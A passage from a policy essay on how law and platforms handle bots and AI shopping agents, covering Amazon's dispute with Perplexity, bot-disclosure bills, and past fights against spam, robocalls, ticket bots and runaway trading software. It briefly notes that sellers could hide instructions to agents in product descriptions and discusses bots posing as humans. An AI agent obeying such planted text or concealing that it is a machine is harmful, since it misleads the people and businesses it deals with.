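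Amazon's spokeswoman, Lara Hendrickson, said companies offering to buy things for customers should "operate openly" and accept it when a business doesn't want to take part. She compared Muse to a food delivery app, which needs the restaurant's cooperation. The comparison is fair for a service that takes orders and passes them on, but less convincing for a browser on the customer's own computer, since restaurants don't usually ask how customers chose their meals.

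The security argument is stronger. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, Amazon will find fraud harder to detect, because an honest agent can behave like a thief with a stolen password. If Amazon can't tell them apart, it will either cancel some honest orders or accept some fraudulent ones, and the shop often bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase. A dishonest seller might also hide instructions to agents in a product description. Amazon could look for such text, but it can't warn an agent's maker if it doesn't know the agent is there.

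Shops also lose information about their customers. Amir Sarhangi, whose company Skyfire provides payments for agents, said in PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown* that Amazon has always seen what people browse and abandon, but loses that view until checkout when they use an agent. This hurts Amazon, but customers may well consider it a benefit. A shop could recover some of the lost income by charging agents a fee per order, which would at least let customers compare the price of using one.

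Amazon can't manage agents it can't identify, but Perplexity expects Amazon to block any agent that identifies itself. Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could address them by requiring agents to identify themselves and allowing the largest platforms to refuse them only for specific reasons, such as fraud or overloading the website.

### Proposals for a right of access

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a draft US Senate bill from June 2026, covers agents' access to platforms, duties of loyalty to their users, and a federal registry. A duty of loyalty would require an agent's maker to put the user's interests ahead of its own. For example, the agent shouldn't book a hotel room through a website that pays a commission when the same room is cheaper elsewhere. This duty matters more once platforms have to let agents in, because without it Perplexity might steer customers in place of Amazon.

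Warner had proposed something similar in 2019. His ACCESS Act would have let users of the largest platforms authorise outside companies to manage their accounts, provided those companies registered with the Federal Trade Commission. Congress didn't pass it, and the 2026 draft has no legal force either. A registry would also have the same limit as signed requests under Web Bot Auth, because touts would not register.

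Under European Union competition law, whether a website may refuse an agent would depend largely on the website's market power. A small airline could normally refuse any agent, but a dominant company has less freedom. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million for refusing to let JuicePass, an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers, work with its Android Auto system. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be an abuse of dominance even if the app could survive without Android Auto, provided Google hadn't developed the system solely for its own use. Google could justify a refusal by showing that the app would endanger the system's security or that making the two work together was technically impossible.

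It is unclear how the Android Auto judgment would apply to Amazon. Amazon has opened its store to outside sellers and to customers using any browser, but it didn't build the store for other companies' agents. A court would first have to find that Amazon was dominant, and then decide whether the store was more like Android Auto or like something Amazon had built for itself. If the judgment did apply, Amazon would have to produce evidence of the security risks it describes. In the American case, that evidence mattered only to whether the court should grant an injunction.

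The EU's Digital Markets Act covers Amazon's marketplace, so Amazon must already give users, and companies they authorise, continuous access to data that the users provided or generated there. An agent could therefore read the traveller's past orders with her permission, but the rule doesn't oblige Amazon to let the agent place a new order.

### Rules for conduct instead of automation

If agents may enter as their users, a website can't treat automation as proof of wrongdoing. It has to decide what it objects to and apply the rule to everyone. An airline might adopt these:

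| Problem | Rule for every customer | What the airline needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Too many fare searches | 60 an hour per account | Which account is searching |
| Seats held but never paid for | One unpaid booking at a time | Which account made the booking |
| Bookings the customer didn't want | Approval on her phone above £200 | How to reach her |
| Repeated new-customer discounts | One per person | Whether two accounts belong to one person |

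The airline can enforce all these rules without knowing whether a person or a program is clicking, so it has less need for fingerprints and puzzles, which work poorly. But it has more reason to care who opens accounts. A tout with 500 accounts could make 30,000 searches an hour and hold 500 seats without breaking the limits in the first two rows. Conduct rules therefore work only if accounts are hard to open in bulk, or if the airline can tell that one operator controls them.

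Such rules also make the account's owner answerable for her agent. The airline can suspend the traveller if her agent keeps holding seats it doesn't pay for, which gives her a reason to choose a careful agent. This is reasonable when she can see what the agent is doing and stop it, but much less so when the software is at fault. If an update makes one company's agent book every flight twice, and 1,000 customers use it, suspending 1,000 accounts would punish the wrong people. The airline would need to know that the same agent had made all the bookings, and which company to call.

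## Should the law require bots to disclose what they are?

There is a good case for requiring bots to tell people that they are machines, and laws in California and the European Union already require this in some situations. The case for requiring bots to tell websites who runs them and for what purpose is more mixed. Two American bills would require this, one of them only on news sites, but neither exempts journalists or researchers whose work depends on looking like ordinary visitors.

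The duties differ in how much a bot must disclose. A person chatting with a bot needs to know only that it is a machine. Website owners usually also want the operator's name, so that they can limit, charge or refuse that operator.

### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

California passed the first American law of this kind, which took effect on July 1, 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. It applies to accounts on which software does all or nearly all of the posting. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits an operator from using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if he means to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously isn't liable.

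These conditions exclude many bots that pose as people. A bot that pretends to be a satisfied hotel guest in order to sell rooms breaks the law, but one that poses as a human sales assistant and describes the rooms accurately may not, since it deceives the customer only about itself. The Zurich researchers used their Reddit accounts to try to change opinions, not to sell anything or win votes, so the law would probably not have applied even if all their readers had lived in California.

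The law also sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general unfair competition law, but there has been little visible enforcement in seven years. AB 410, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), would have widened the duty to disclose, but a committee held it back in August 2025.

Legislators have had more success with laws about particular kinds of chatbot. California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so nobody has to prove what the company intended. The state added a law on customer service chatbots in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Gioino's *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed two bills in October to stop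 AI chatbots from posing as humans. Companies that sell chatbots to the public are much easier to find than people who run fake accounts.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. If a system deals directly with people, the provider must design it so that they learn it is an AI no later than the first exchange. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and four months is too short to judge how the authorities will use this power.

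Under Article 50, if the traveller's agent phones a hotel to say she will arrive late, the agent's provider has to make sure the receptionist learns that the caller is an AI. This duty doesn't apply when the agent fills in the hotel's booking form, because it is then dealing with software. Article 50 therefore does little to help websites recognise agents.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, although systems already on the market in August got until December 2026 to comply. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it. An influence campaign that did the same might claim this exception, though it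 would have to name someone willing to take responsibility.

Labelling rules can also harm people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* objects to proposals that would make platforms quickly label or remove content, because bots are hard to identify and such rules could silence the people they are supposed to protect. A platform that can be fined for missing a bot, but not for mislabelling a person, will mislabel a lot of people. California avoids this by putting the duty to disclose on whoever uses the bot rather than on the platform, but the state then has to find that person itself.

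### Telling websites whose bot has arrived

Publishers want hidden bots to identify themselves because these bots cost them money and publishers don't know whom to charge. In AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, an executive at Axel Springer, which owns Politico, says managing bots now accounts for 25% of Politico's hosting costs. The head of the Tampa Bay Times says bots make it harder to serve readers. Both companies support the federal bill, which their trade association, the News/Media Alliance, wrote.

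The EFF replies that the real problem is crawling too aggressively, which websites can limit without knowing who is responsible. Such limits work on a crawler with one network address, but an operator can hide aggressive crawling by spreading it across many addresses. If an operator fetches a million pages through 100,000 household connections, each address requests only ten pages, which is too few for any sensible limit to stop.

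The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915, 2026). The New York bill is the State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (S9934-A, 2026).

| | H.R. 9915 | S9934-A |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Any website or online service | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York |
| What a bot must disclose | Its identity, including through an accurate user-agent string, and its specific purpose, including proposed uses of the content | Its software, version and company in the user-agent string, and every possible use of the content |
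| What is illegal | Using an undisclosed bot in a way reasonably likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation; intentionally making a bot look human in connection with generative AI | Using an undisclosed bot in a way that would burden a news source's operation or cause it economic harm |
| Maximum penalty | $53,000 per violation | $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Who can sue | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | New York's attorney general |
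| When it takes effect | 180 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law |

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the federal bill on July 23, 2026, with one co-sponsor from each party. Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026) lists The New York Times, News Corp and Reddit among its supporters. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and was still there on September 23 (Brown, 2026, *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

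New York's legislature passed S9934-A on June 5. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) reported in *Web Scraping Digest* that Governor Hochul had not signed it by October 13, so Bloomberg Government's headline, *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*, was premature. A New York governor's ten days to decide on a bill, not counting Sundays, start only when the legislature formally delivers it. In 2025 Hochul decided many of the best-known bills at a deadline in December, and most of those she signed that day came with changes negotiated with lawmakers, according to City & State (2025). The final text of S9934-A could therefore differ from the version in the table.

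Both bills define a bot too broadly. The definitions include any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website, even if a person performs each step. "User agent" is the technical term for a browser, so a literal reading would make Chrome a bot. It would also be an undisclosed one, because it does not tell websites why the person using it wants the page. Courts would surely avoid this result, but an explicit reference to automation would have ruled it out.

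### Three visitors under the federal bill

Suppose a data company copies a million articles to sell to AI developers. It sends the requests through household internet connections and labels each one as coming from Chrome. The bill clearly prohibits this, because the company is intentionally making its bot look human in connection with generative AI. The FTC would not need to show harm. If the company instead sold the articles to a hedge fund that didn't use generative AI, the FTC would have to show that the copying was reasonably likely to damage or burden the publisher's website or business.

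The size of the penalty is much less clear, because the bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. The maximum is $53,000 if copying the million articles is a single violation, and $53 billion if each request is a separate one. No court would impose the larger sum, but the company can't tell from the bill how large a penalty it risks.

The bill also applies to anyone who directs or causes the use of a harmful hidden bot, so an AI developer that ordered the articles could be liable too. Brown advises companies to ask how their suppliers collect data. But a developer that bought the articles only after the data company had copied them might not be liable, because it didn't cause the copying. Data companies could exploit this gap by collecting first and looking for customers later.

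The bill's definition of a bot names AI agents, so it covers a shopping agent in the traveller's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. If the agent sends only the browser's ordinary user-agent string, it hasn't disclosed that an agent is choosing the clicks, and it probably counts as a stealth bot. But buying one suitcase puts no real load on Amazon's servers. Amazon might argue that the agent burdens its *commercial* operation by skipping the advertisements, and the bill does not rule this out.

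The rule against looking human could apply even if no one was harmed, because the agent runs on a generative model. The result depends on intent. Perplexity's refusal to show Amazon when its Assistant was active looks like intentional concealment, but Perplexity could answer that the request comes from its user's browser and that it never claimed a person was clicking. The traveller would have a good defence, because she has probably never heard of a user-agent string.

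H.R. 9915 might also make it harder for Perplexity to put the responsibility on its users. The Ninth Circuit decided that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers, but the bill covers anyone who deploys a harmful hidden bot or causes someone else to, which could include both. New York's bill has a similar problem when an agent reads the news for its user. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objects in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) that the bill leaves unclear who is responsible when a service acts at a customer's direction.

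The third visitor is a journalist's tool that checks whether a shop charges people different prices. It visits the same product page 200 times from different towns, looking each time like an ordinary browser. If it identified itself as a bot, the shop could show it one standard price. The EFF mentions two similar investigations of Amazon. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers that posed as Firefox to examine how Amazon ranked its own brands, and ProPublica simulated an ordinary customer to show that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

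The journalist's tool is plainly a stealth bot under the bill. Its 200 page views won't burden the shop's website, but a published story about the shop's prices might well hurt its business. The bill refers to the *manner* of access, so the better reading is that the harm must come from the visits, not the story. Whether it is illegal for the tool to look human depends on whether it uses AI, which makes no difference to the shop. The rule does not apply if a simple script records the prices. It may apply if an AI model reads the same pages, and the FTC would not have to show harm. The bill has no exception for journalism. The shop could not sue her under it, but the FTC or a state attorney general could.

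### Anonymous research and undefined harm

A website that knows who runs a bot can also use that information to block its critics. The EFF gives the example of Facebook, which closed the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation. If the law required disclosure, researchers might have to either identify themselves and lose access or hide their identity and risk a penalty.

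The Internet Archive (2026) objects that New York's bill could stop not only abusive bots but also useful ones, such as those libraries use to save disappearing websites. The bill requires a crawler to disclose every purpose the content it collects *could* serve, but a library that saves a newspaper's front page today can't list what historians will do with it in 2080. Even a crawler that gives its name honestly would count as a stealth crawler under the bill if its list of purposes were incomplete.

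Under New York's bill, failing to disclose is illegal only if the crawler also does harm, so supporters can reply that honest archives are unlikely to be penalised. But the bill counts any economic harm and doesn't define it. That could include a newspaper losing a subscription because an archive lets someone read an old article for free, or losing readers because a price-comparison site copied its product reviews. The attorney general would have to show that the crawler was used in a way that would cause harm, but not that it had injured anyone. NetChoice also objects that an operator could be penalised without knowing that a website counted as a news source.

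The federal bill gives the FTC no power to issue regulations clarifying what counts as a "commercial" burden, so courts would have to work it out over several years. Congress could fix much of this by limiting the harm rule to technical burdens, such as slowing a website down or evading its limits on requests, and leaving disputes over lost sales to copyright and contract law.

Courts have already been asked whether researchers have a constitutional right to use disguised tools. *Robots Welcome?* (Gold and Latonero, 2018) reports that in 2018 a federal court in Washington allowed academic researchers and a news organisation to challenge the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on free-speech grounds. In 2020 the court ended the case without having to settle the constitutional question, because it decided that the Act did not make breaking a website's terms a crime. H.R. 9915 would prohibit the disguise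 itself, so a court could not avoid the question so easily.

A disclosure law could exempt research that collects little data, does not slow the website down and serves the public. Companies would try to use the exemption, so somebody would have to decide who qualified. Asking researchers to register in advance would make that easier, but a reporter investigating a government would reasonably refuse to tell that government her plans. It seems better to let her explain herself afterwards, and only if someone complains. Anonymous credentials like those Rescorla and Barnes propose would help bots that only need to hide their operator's name. They wouldn't help a researcher using bots to test a shop's prices, because the shop could still show every bot the same price.

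The EFF also worries about a subpoena power in New York's bill. Before suing anyone, a news company can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes an internet provider identify an alleged violator. The clerk must issue it, and the bill doesn't require the company to show evidence first. The EFF and other civil society groups asked Hochul to veto the bill partly for this reason. Martinez and colleagues add that nothing appears to limit how the company uses the name.

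These subpoenas may often identify the wrong person. If a scraper uses a household connection, the internet provider will name the household, which may not know that its cheap TV box is relaying someone else's traffic. The publisher would then need a second subpoena for the proxy service, which may be abroad or keep no records. If a judge had to review the evidence first, the judge could ask whether the address was likely to lead to the scraper's operator.

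### Operators who ignore the law

Neither bill does much about operators who can't be found or made to pay. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, told AdExchanger that many stealth bots come from Russia and China. An American court can order a Russian company to pay $53,000, but it can't collect the money unless the company has property the court can reach. The operators' American customers are easier to reach, and the federal bill's rule on causing someone to use a harmful bot may apply to them. But IP addresses are weak evidence of where an operator is, since operators can rent connections in other countries.

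Enforcers would also have to prove that a visitor was a bot. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* explains that a hidden crawler can look like an ordinary visitor to the publisher, and the detectors described earlier can mistake people for bots. These errors matter less in court than on a website, because a website has to judge every visitor within seconds, while the FTC can spend months on one company and needs to show only that the company probably broke the law. Detection only has to identify a suspect, and investigators can then demand contracts, invoices and source code. The bill gives them six years to sue, which leaves time for a former employee to come forward.

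A website can also set a trap to find out where its data ends up, even if nobody recognised the bot that took it. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies. Reddit alleged that it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity was giving out the post's contents within hours. Such traps work less well against ticket touts and vote-riggers, who don't publish what they collect.

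How well penalties deter a company that *can* be found depends on how large they are and how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose a scraping company makes an extra $1 million a year by hiding its bots. If the FTC treats the whole year as a single violation, the maximum penalty is $53,000, which won't deter the company even if it is certain to be caught. If each day counts as a separate violation, the maximum is about $19.3 million, and a 6% chance of paying it is enough to make hiding unprofitable. Under New York's bill, one violation lasting all year could cost up to about $5.5 million, so the chance of paying it would have to be at least 19%. Defining what counts as one violation would therefore deter companies more than a modest increase in the penalty.

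Penalties of that size would also change the comparison between signing and hiding. In the earlier example, an airline allowed signed agents 10 searches a minute and people 30, so it had to catch more than two thirds of unsigned bots before their operators did better by signing. Suppose the risk of a penalty costs a hidden operator as much as 15 searches a minute are worth to him. He then does better by signing if

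10 > 30(1 − *q*) − 15,

where *q* is the chance that the airline blocks him. The airline has to catch only a little more than one in six. A tout would still not sign, since signing would cost him all his accounts.

Neither bill requires a signature, and an honest user-agent string would satisfy the rule on identity. But once there is a penalty for hiding a bot's identity, a company has more reason to worry about other people's bots using its name. If it signs all its requests, it can show that an unsigned request using its name didn't come through its normal system. The card that Guerreiro and colleagues propose could also give websites the bot's purpose, which is hard to fit into a user-agent string.

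Disclosure still hurts an agent's maker if websites use it only to refuse the agent. The federal bill would require Comet to identify itself to Amazon but would let Amazon refuse it, whereas the draft AI AGENT Act deals with access as well as disclosure.

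## How were earlier kinds of automation brought under control?

Mailbox providers and financial regulators have brought email spam and automated share trading under reasonable control. The United States has had much less success against automated phone calls and ticket bots, although Congress passed a law against each. Companies that let spam or harmful automated trading through usually lost money. But phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, and the FTC alleges that the largest American ticket seller profited from brokers who broke its rules.

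| What was automated | Who acted | What they required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending advertisements by email | Mailbox providers, brand owners, card networks | Proof of the sender's domain, a good reputation, no card payments for counterfeits | Spam fell from about 82% of email in 2010 to 47% in 2024, and filters stop most of it |
| Phoning people with recorded messages | US Congress and communications regulator | A signed caller number | Americans still got 44.5 billion such calls in ten months of 2025 |
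| Buying tickets above the limit | US Congress and FTC | No evasion of ticket limits | One round of cases by early 2025, several since |
| Placing orders for shares | US and EU financial regulators | Limits, testing, labels, a way to stop | Expensive errors still happen, but regulators can find the firm responsible |

### Email signatures and reputation

Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a spammer could pose as a bank. Three standards now make this harder. With SPF, the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. With DKIM, those servers sign each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key in the bank's domain records. DMARC lets the bank ask receivers to reject messages that use its domain but fail these checks.

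A spammer can pass all three by registering a domain and signing everything he sends. The signatures are still useful because mailbox providers such as Gmail track how people react to each domain's messages. A new domain starts with little trust, so a spammer who abandons a bad one cannot immediately send a million messages from the next. Providers also use shared blocklists of known spam sources and filters that examine the text. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users has had to authenticate them, make marketing email easy to unsubscribe from, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

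The percentages in the table come from Kaspersky, a security company. Some of the measures behind the improvement have also hurt honest senders. Someone who runs her own small mail server may find that Gmail puts her messages in the junk folder, and she has nobody at Gmail to ask why.

Filters don't need to catch everything to hurt spammers, because each message earns so little. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in almost 500 million spam messages so that they led to the researchers' own copies of the spammers' websites. In the largest campaign, which advertised a pharmacy, about 350 million emails led to 28 attempts to buy something, or one in 12.5 million. (The copied shop showed an error message instead of taking payment.)

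The 28 orders brought in about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails. An extra cost of a thousandth of a cent per email would have exceeded the campaign's revenue. Four years earlier, Laurie and Clayton's calculation about proof of work had assumed a sales rate about 375 times as high. The researchers concluded that spammers were "economically susceptible to new defenses", CircleID (2008) reported. A filter that stops half of the messages that used to get through roughly halves a spammer's income, even if it never identifies the spammer.

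### Cutting off spammers' payments

Spam also had a chokepoint that nobody had measured, the banks that received customers' money. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study. The team collected almost a billion links from spam messages, 93 million of them different, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). They sorted the shops behind the links by sales network and placed test orders, since a card payment reveals the seller's bank.

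A spammer could replace a blocked domain in a day for a few dollars, but few banks were willing to handle card payments for counterfeit pills. *Click Trajectories* therefore suggested fighting spam by cutting off these payments, without blocking any email. McCoy (2016) describes how this works for counterfeit goods. An investigator buys something from the seller, identifies the merchant account that took the payment, and complains to Visa or Mastercard, which can then press the bank to close the account.

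Microsoft began making such complaints in November 2011, about shops that sold cheap copies of its software. Slides by Savage (2013), who co-wrote *Click Trajectories*, reproduce messages that the shops' organisers then sent to their advertisers. On November 20, an organiser wrote that a bank had frozen the organiser's accounts. A message two days later announced a closure while the organiser looked for a new way to take payments. By Savage's account, 90% of the networks selling such software folded, and new ones soon closed too. Efforts against online pharmacies were less thorough but still had a significant effect. Savage was assessing an idea he had helped to develop, and slides aren't a controlled study, but the organisers also blamed the banks.

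The payment companies that served counterfeiters adapted by trying to recognise investigators. McCoy reports that they used ordinary anti-fraud software to reject suspicious orders and shared blacklists of people they thought were making test purchases. They then had the same problem as a website that blocks bots, because they lost a sale each time they mistook a customer for an investigator.

Sellers can also turn to cryptocurrency, but their customers may not follow. In *Undermining Cybercrime* (2017), Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When vDOS gave up regulated payment companies for Bitcoin, customers who had paid through those companies were unlikely to switch. More people now know how to use cryptocurrency, so a similar service might keep more of its customers.

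Payment controls suit abuse that depends on many ordinary people buying something. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues point out in *Priceless* (2012) that spam advertising makes no economic sense without those buyers. The same controls could hurt shops that sell fake accounts or phone codes. They would do little about a government that posts propaganda through a thousand accounts, because the readers don't pay for anything.

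### Why signed phone calls did not stop robocalls

Robocalls are calls that software dials, usually to play a recorded message. Many illegal ones show a false caller number, which makes people more likely to answer and the caller harder to find. In 2019, Congress passed a law to make phone companies digitally sign caller numbers under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, and the largest companies had to start by the end of June 2021.

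When someone makes a call, her phone company attaches a signed record with the caller's number, the company's name and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and has checked that she may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't checked the number. A C usually means it only passed the call on, for instance from abroad. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and may use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

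Five years later, only 54.8% of calls arrive with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software. Calls with better grades are less likely to be robocalls. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade calls. But A is by far the most common grade. At these rates, 10,000 calls would include about 54 robocalls graded A, 22 graded B and 62 graded C, so almost two in five signed robocalls have the best grade.

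Illegal calls get even higher ratings. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from America's communications regulator, cites an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls have an A rating. It also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of large banks, shops and healthcare companies. More than half had an A or a B.

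Some of these signatures are accurate. A fraudster can rent a real phone number, and his phone company can truthfully confirm that the number is his. Some illegal calls would therefore get an A even if every company followed the rules.

Other signatures are wrong because the caller pays the company that grades the call. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that these companies are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A grades to 3,978 calls that used a false caller number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's claim to be entitled to use the numbers. In many other cases, the company that signs the call doesn't know who the caller is because it sold its service through a reseller.

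Calls also lose their signatures when they pass through older telephone networks, which cannot carry them. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest American phone companies was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some companies were sending calls through older networks to remove their own names from the calls.

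The number of robocalls has barely changed. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports 44.5 billion in the first ten months of that year, almost 2% more than in the same months of 2024, though October's total was 24% lower than a year earlier. These figures include calls people want, such as appointment reminders, so the number of illegal calls could have changed more than the total.

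Phone companies could probably stop many illegal calls without better cryptography. One company's analysis, which the FCC cites, traced 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers, out of almost 11,000 companies registered with the FCC. Signatures help investigators find those carriers, but other companies still accept their calls. In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring every phone company to check the owners, finances and record of any company whose calls it carries. It also asked whether the body that oversees signing should be able to immediately suspend a company for egregious abuse.

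Email and phone signatures are technically similar, and dishonest senders can use both. But Gmail can send a badly behaved domain's messages to the junk folder, and it has reason to because its users dislike spam. Web Bot Auth will also depend on whether websites record how signed bots behave and block the bad ones.

### Why the ticket law achieved little

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to get around the measures ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. It also prohibits anyone who took part in the evasion, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. The FTC had enforced the Act only once before President Trump ordered a reform of ticketing in March 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

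In 2021, the FTC alleged that three groups of ticket brokers had used automated software and hundreds of fictitious accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to $31.6 million, but the Department of Justice agreed that if the brokers paid about $3.7 million and met other conditions, it would suspend the rest.

The FTC has been more active since 2025. In August of that year it sued Key Investment Group, a broker that it says used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) sets out the FTC's allegation that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per account. The alleged scheme was a Sybil attack that used only three more accounts than the 46 needed to stay within the limit. Reselling the tickets allegedly brought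 in $119,227, or about $2,400 per account, far more than any plausible sign-up charge.

Key Investment Group, a broker, argued that the BOTS Act did not apply because it did not use bots. In April 2026 the court disagreed, because the Act applies to "any person" and its main provisions never use the word "bot". The court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, but its reading matters because brokers can hire people to do what bots do.

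The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, evaded limits on ticket purchases. Its buyers used hundreds of accounts, thousands of virtual card numbers, and proxy services that hid their network addresses. Before one concert, an owner told more than fifty of them to "buy all we can", and to use a new account, card number and email address if they had already bought tickets. Over three years, Elite Events bought 86,869 tickets to events where it exceeded the limit, and made more than $3.5 million from reselling them, or about $40 a ticket.

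The FTC settlement announced in July 2026 imposed a penalty of more than $10.7 million, about three times that profit. A broker facing the full penalty would lose money on average if it had a one-in-three chance of being caught. But Elite Events and its owners said they couldn't pay, so they owe only $300,000 unless they lied about their finances. That is less than a tenth of the profit, which would not deter a similar broker even if the broker were certain to be caught. The settlement also permanently bans the owners from using these methods, which may hurt them more than the payment.

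Ticketmaster was far better placed than the FTC to stop the brokers. It handles ticketing for about 80% of major American concert venues, and also runs a platform where brokers resell tickets. The FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025. The plaintiffs say an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. They also quote an executive who wrote in an email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy", and allege that Ticketmaster rejected outside identity checks in 2021 because they were "too effective".

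If this is true, Ticketmaster had already done the hardest part of controlling bots, tying the accounts to their operators, and chose not to act on what it knew. Regulators say it collected $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). Ticketmaster argues that it enforces ticket limits and isn't liable for what brokers do. A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026, and the company still calls the case "misguided" (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The FTC wants the trial to start in April 2028 and Live Nation wants October, so a verdict is unlikely until about 12 years after Congress passed the Act.

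### Limits on trading software

Software places most orders on large stock exchanges. A trading program must send its orders through a firm that belongs to the exchange, usually a broker. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, makes these brokers responsible for the orders they send. According to the law firm WilmerHale, they must have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. For example, if a client has a limit of $10 million in outstanding purchases and already has $9.5 million, the broker's software should reject a $1 million order before it reaches the exchange.

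The EU's MiFID II rules, in force since January 2018, go further. Firms must tell their regulator that they use trading algorithms, test the algorithms before use, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. They must also label orders generated by an algorithm and record which algorithm it was and who was responsible for it. High-frequency traders need a licence, and exchanges must be able to halt trading. A regulator who sees strange orders can therefore find the program and the people behind it, which a website owner usually cannot do with a strange visitor.

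The American rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when a broker called Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Its software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had just installed new code, but according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician forgot to copy it to one of the servers and nobody checked. That server still had old code that Knight no longer used. The old code had once stopped sending small orders when the customer's order was complete, but programmers had moved this feature and never retested it.

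The new type of order activated the old code, which kept sending orders when it should have stopped. According to the SEC, it turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, so those servers began running the old code too.

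A simple check could have prevented nearly all of this. Before sending a new order for *n* shares, the software needs to confirm that

*filled* + *open* + *n* ≤ *ordered*,

where *filled* is the number of shares already traded for the customer, *open* is the number in orders still waiting, and *ordered* is the number the customer asked for. The check has to be separate from the code that creates the orders, or the same mistake could disable both. Finance Magnates reports that the SEC faulted Knight for having no such comparison between the orders entering its router and those leaving it. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them, much as nobody at OpenAI acted in time on its agents' written doubts.

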